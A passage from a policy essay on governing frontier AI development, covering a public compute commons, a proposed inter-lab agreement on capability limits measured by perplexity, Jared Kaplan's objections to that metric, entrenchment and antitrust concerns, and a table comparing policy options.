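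Scale is the main obstacle. Renting 100,000 H100s at $3 an hour each costs about $2.6 billion a year, which is more than most research programmes could afford but only about 5% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Such a cluster could test frontier models or train good specialised ones, but could not keep up with the leaders for long. It would also leave labs free to keep models to themselves. If the researchers published a model with dangerous abilities, nobody could recall it, so a serious commons would need its own safety reviews.

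### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would rise over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal goes further than the accord because it would require a lab without adequate safeguards to stop.

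They suggested perplexity as the metric, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* words a probability of *pᵢ*, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would score 8, and a better model would score lower. Measuring perplexity takes little compute, and the score usually falls steadily as developers train larger models on more text.

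Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This can make it much better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting text, so a lab at the limit could keep adding the abilities that worry governments most.

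Kaplan's objections are serious, but they apply mainly to this measure. Labs could instead use a set of tests in cyber operations, biology and AI research. These would be harder to agree on and would need regular replacement, because models quickly become too capable for them. Any such limit would address only the capability route. It would also have to cover unreleased models, because otherwise a lab could stop releasing new models and keep developing them privately.

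A slowdown agreed by the leaders might also entrench them, and how much depends on what they slow. If the leader stops at a fixed level of capability, a rival six months behind can catch up in about six months. If everyone slows down equally, the gap lasts longer. At the current doubling rate, a lab with a four-month lead has a time horizon 2.2 times as long as its rival's. If both labs halve their speed, the ratio stays the same, but the follower now needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader can keep selling the better product during that time.

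Requiring expensive proof of safeguards would add to this advantage, since the largest labs can most easily afford it. A fixed limit with publicly funded testing would therefore be fairer to smaller developers than an equal slowdown. The limit would still not bind Chinese labs unless they joined.

The labs would need the government's help even to make such an agreement without legal risk. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate American antitrust law, whatever their reasons. A court might accept a safety agreement, but a lab's lawyers would want some assurance first.

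### Which routes each option reaches

| Option | Routes it mainly reaches | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Capability | People, money, infrastructure |
| Federal review before release | Capability | People, money, infrastructure |
| Competition policy | Money, infrastructure | Capability, people |
| Binding licences and audits | Capability, some infrastructure | People, money, foreign labs |
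| Single national or allied project | All four, inside the project | All four, outside it |
| International inspection | Infrastructure for training | Finished models, people, money |
| Deterrence and non-proliferation | Infrastructure, theft of models | People, money, domestic misuse |
| Public compute and research commons | Infrastructure, people | Unreleased models, money |
| Agreed limits on capability | Capability | People, money, infrastructure |

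Hardly any of the options apply to researchers themselves, and the one precedent for a strict control is discouraging. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Congress could apply the same rule to some AI research. But most nuclear weapons research took place in government laboratories with cleared staff, while frontier labs employ people from all over the world who can take their skills abroad.
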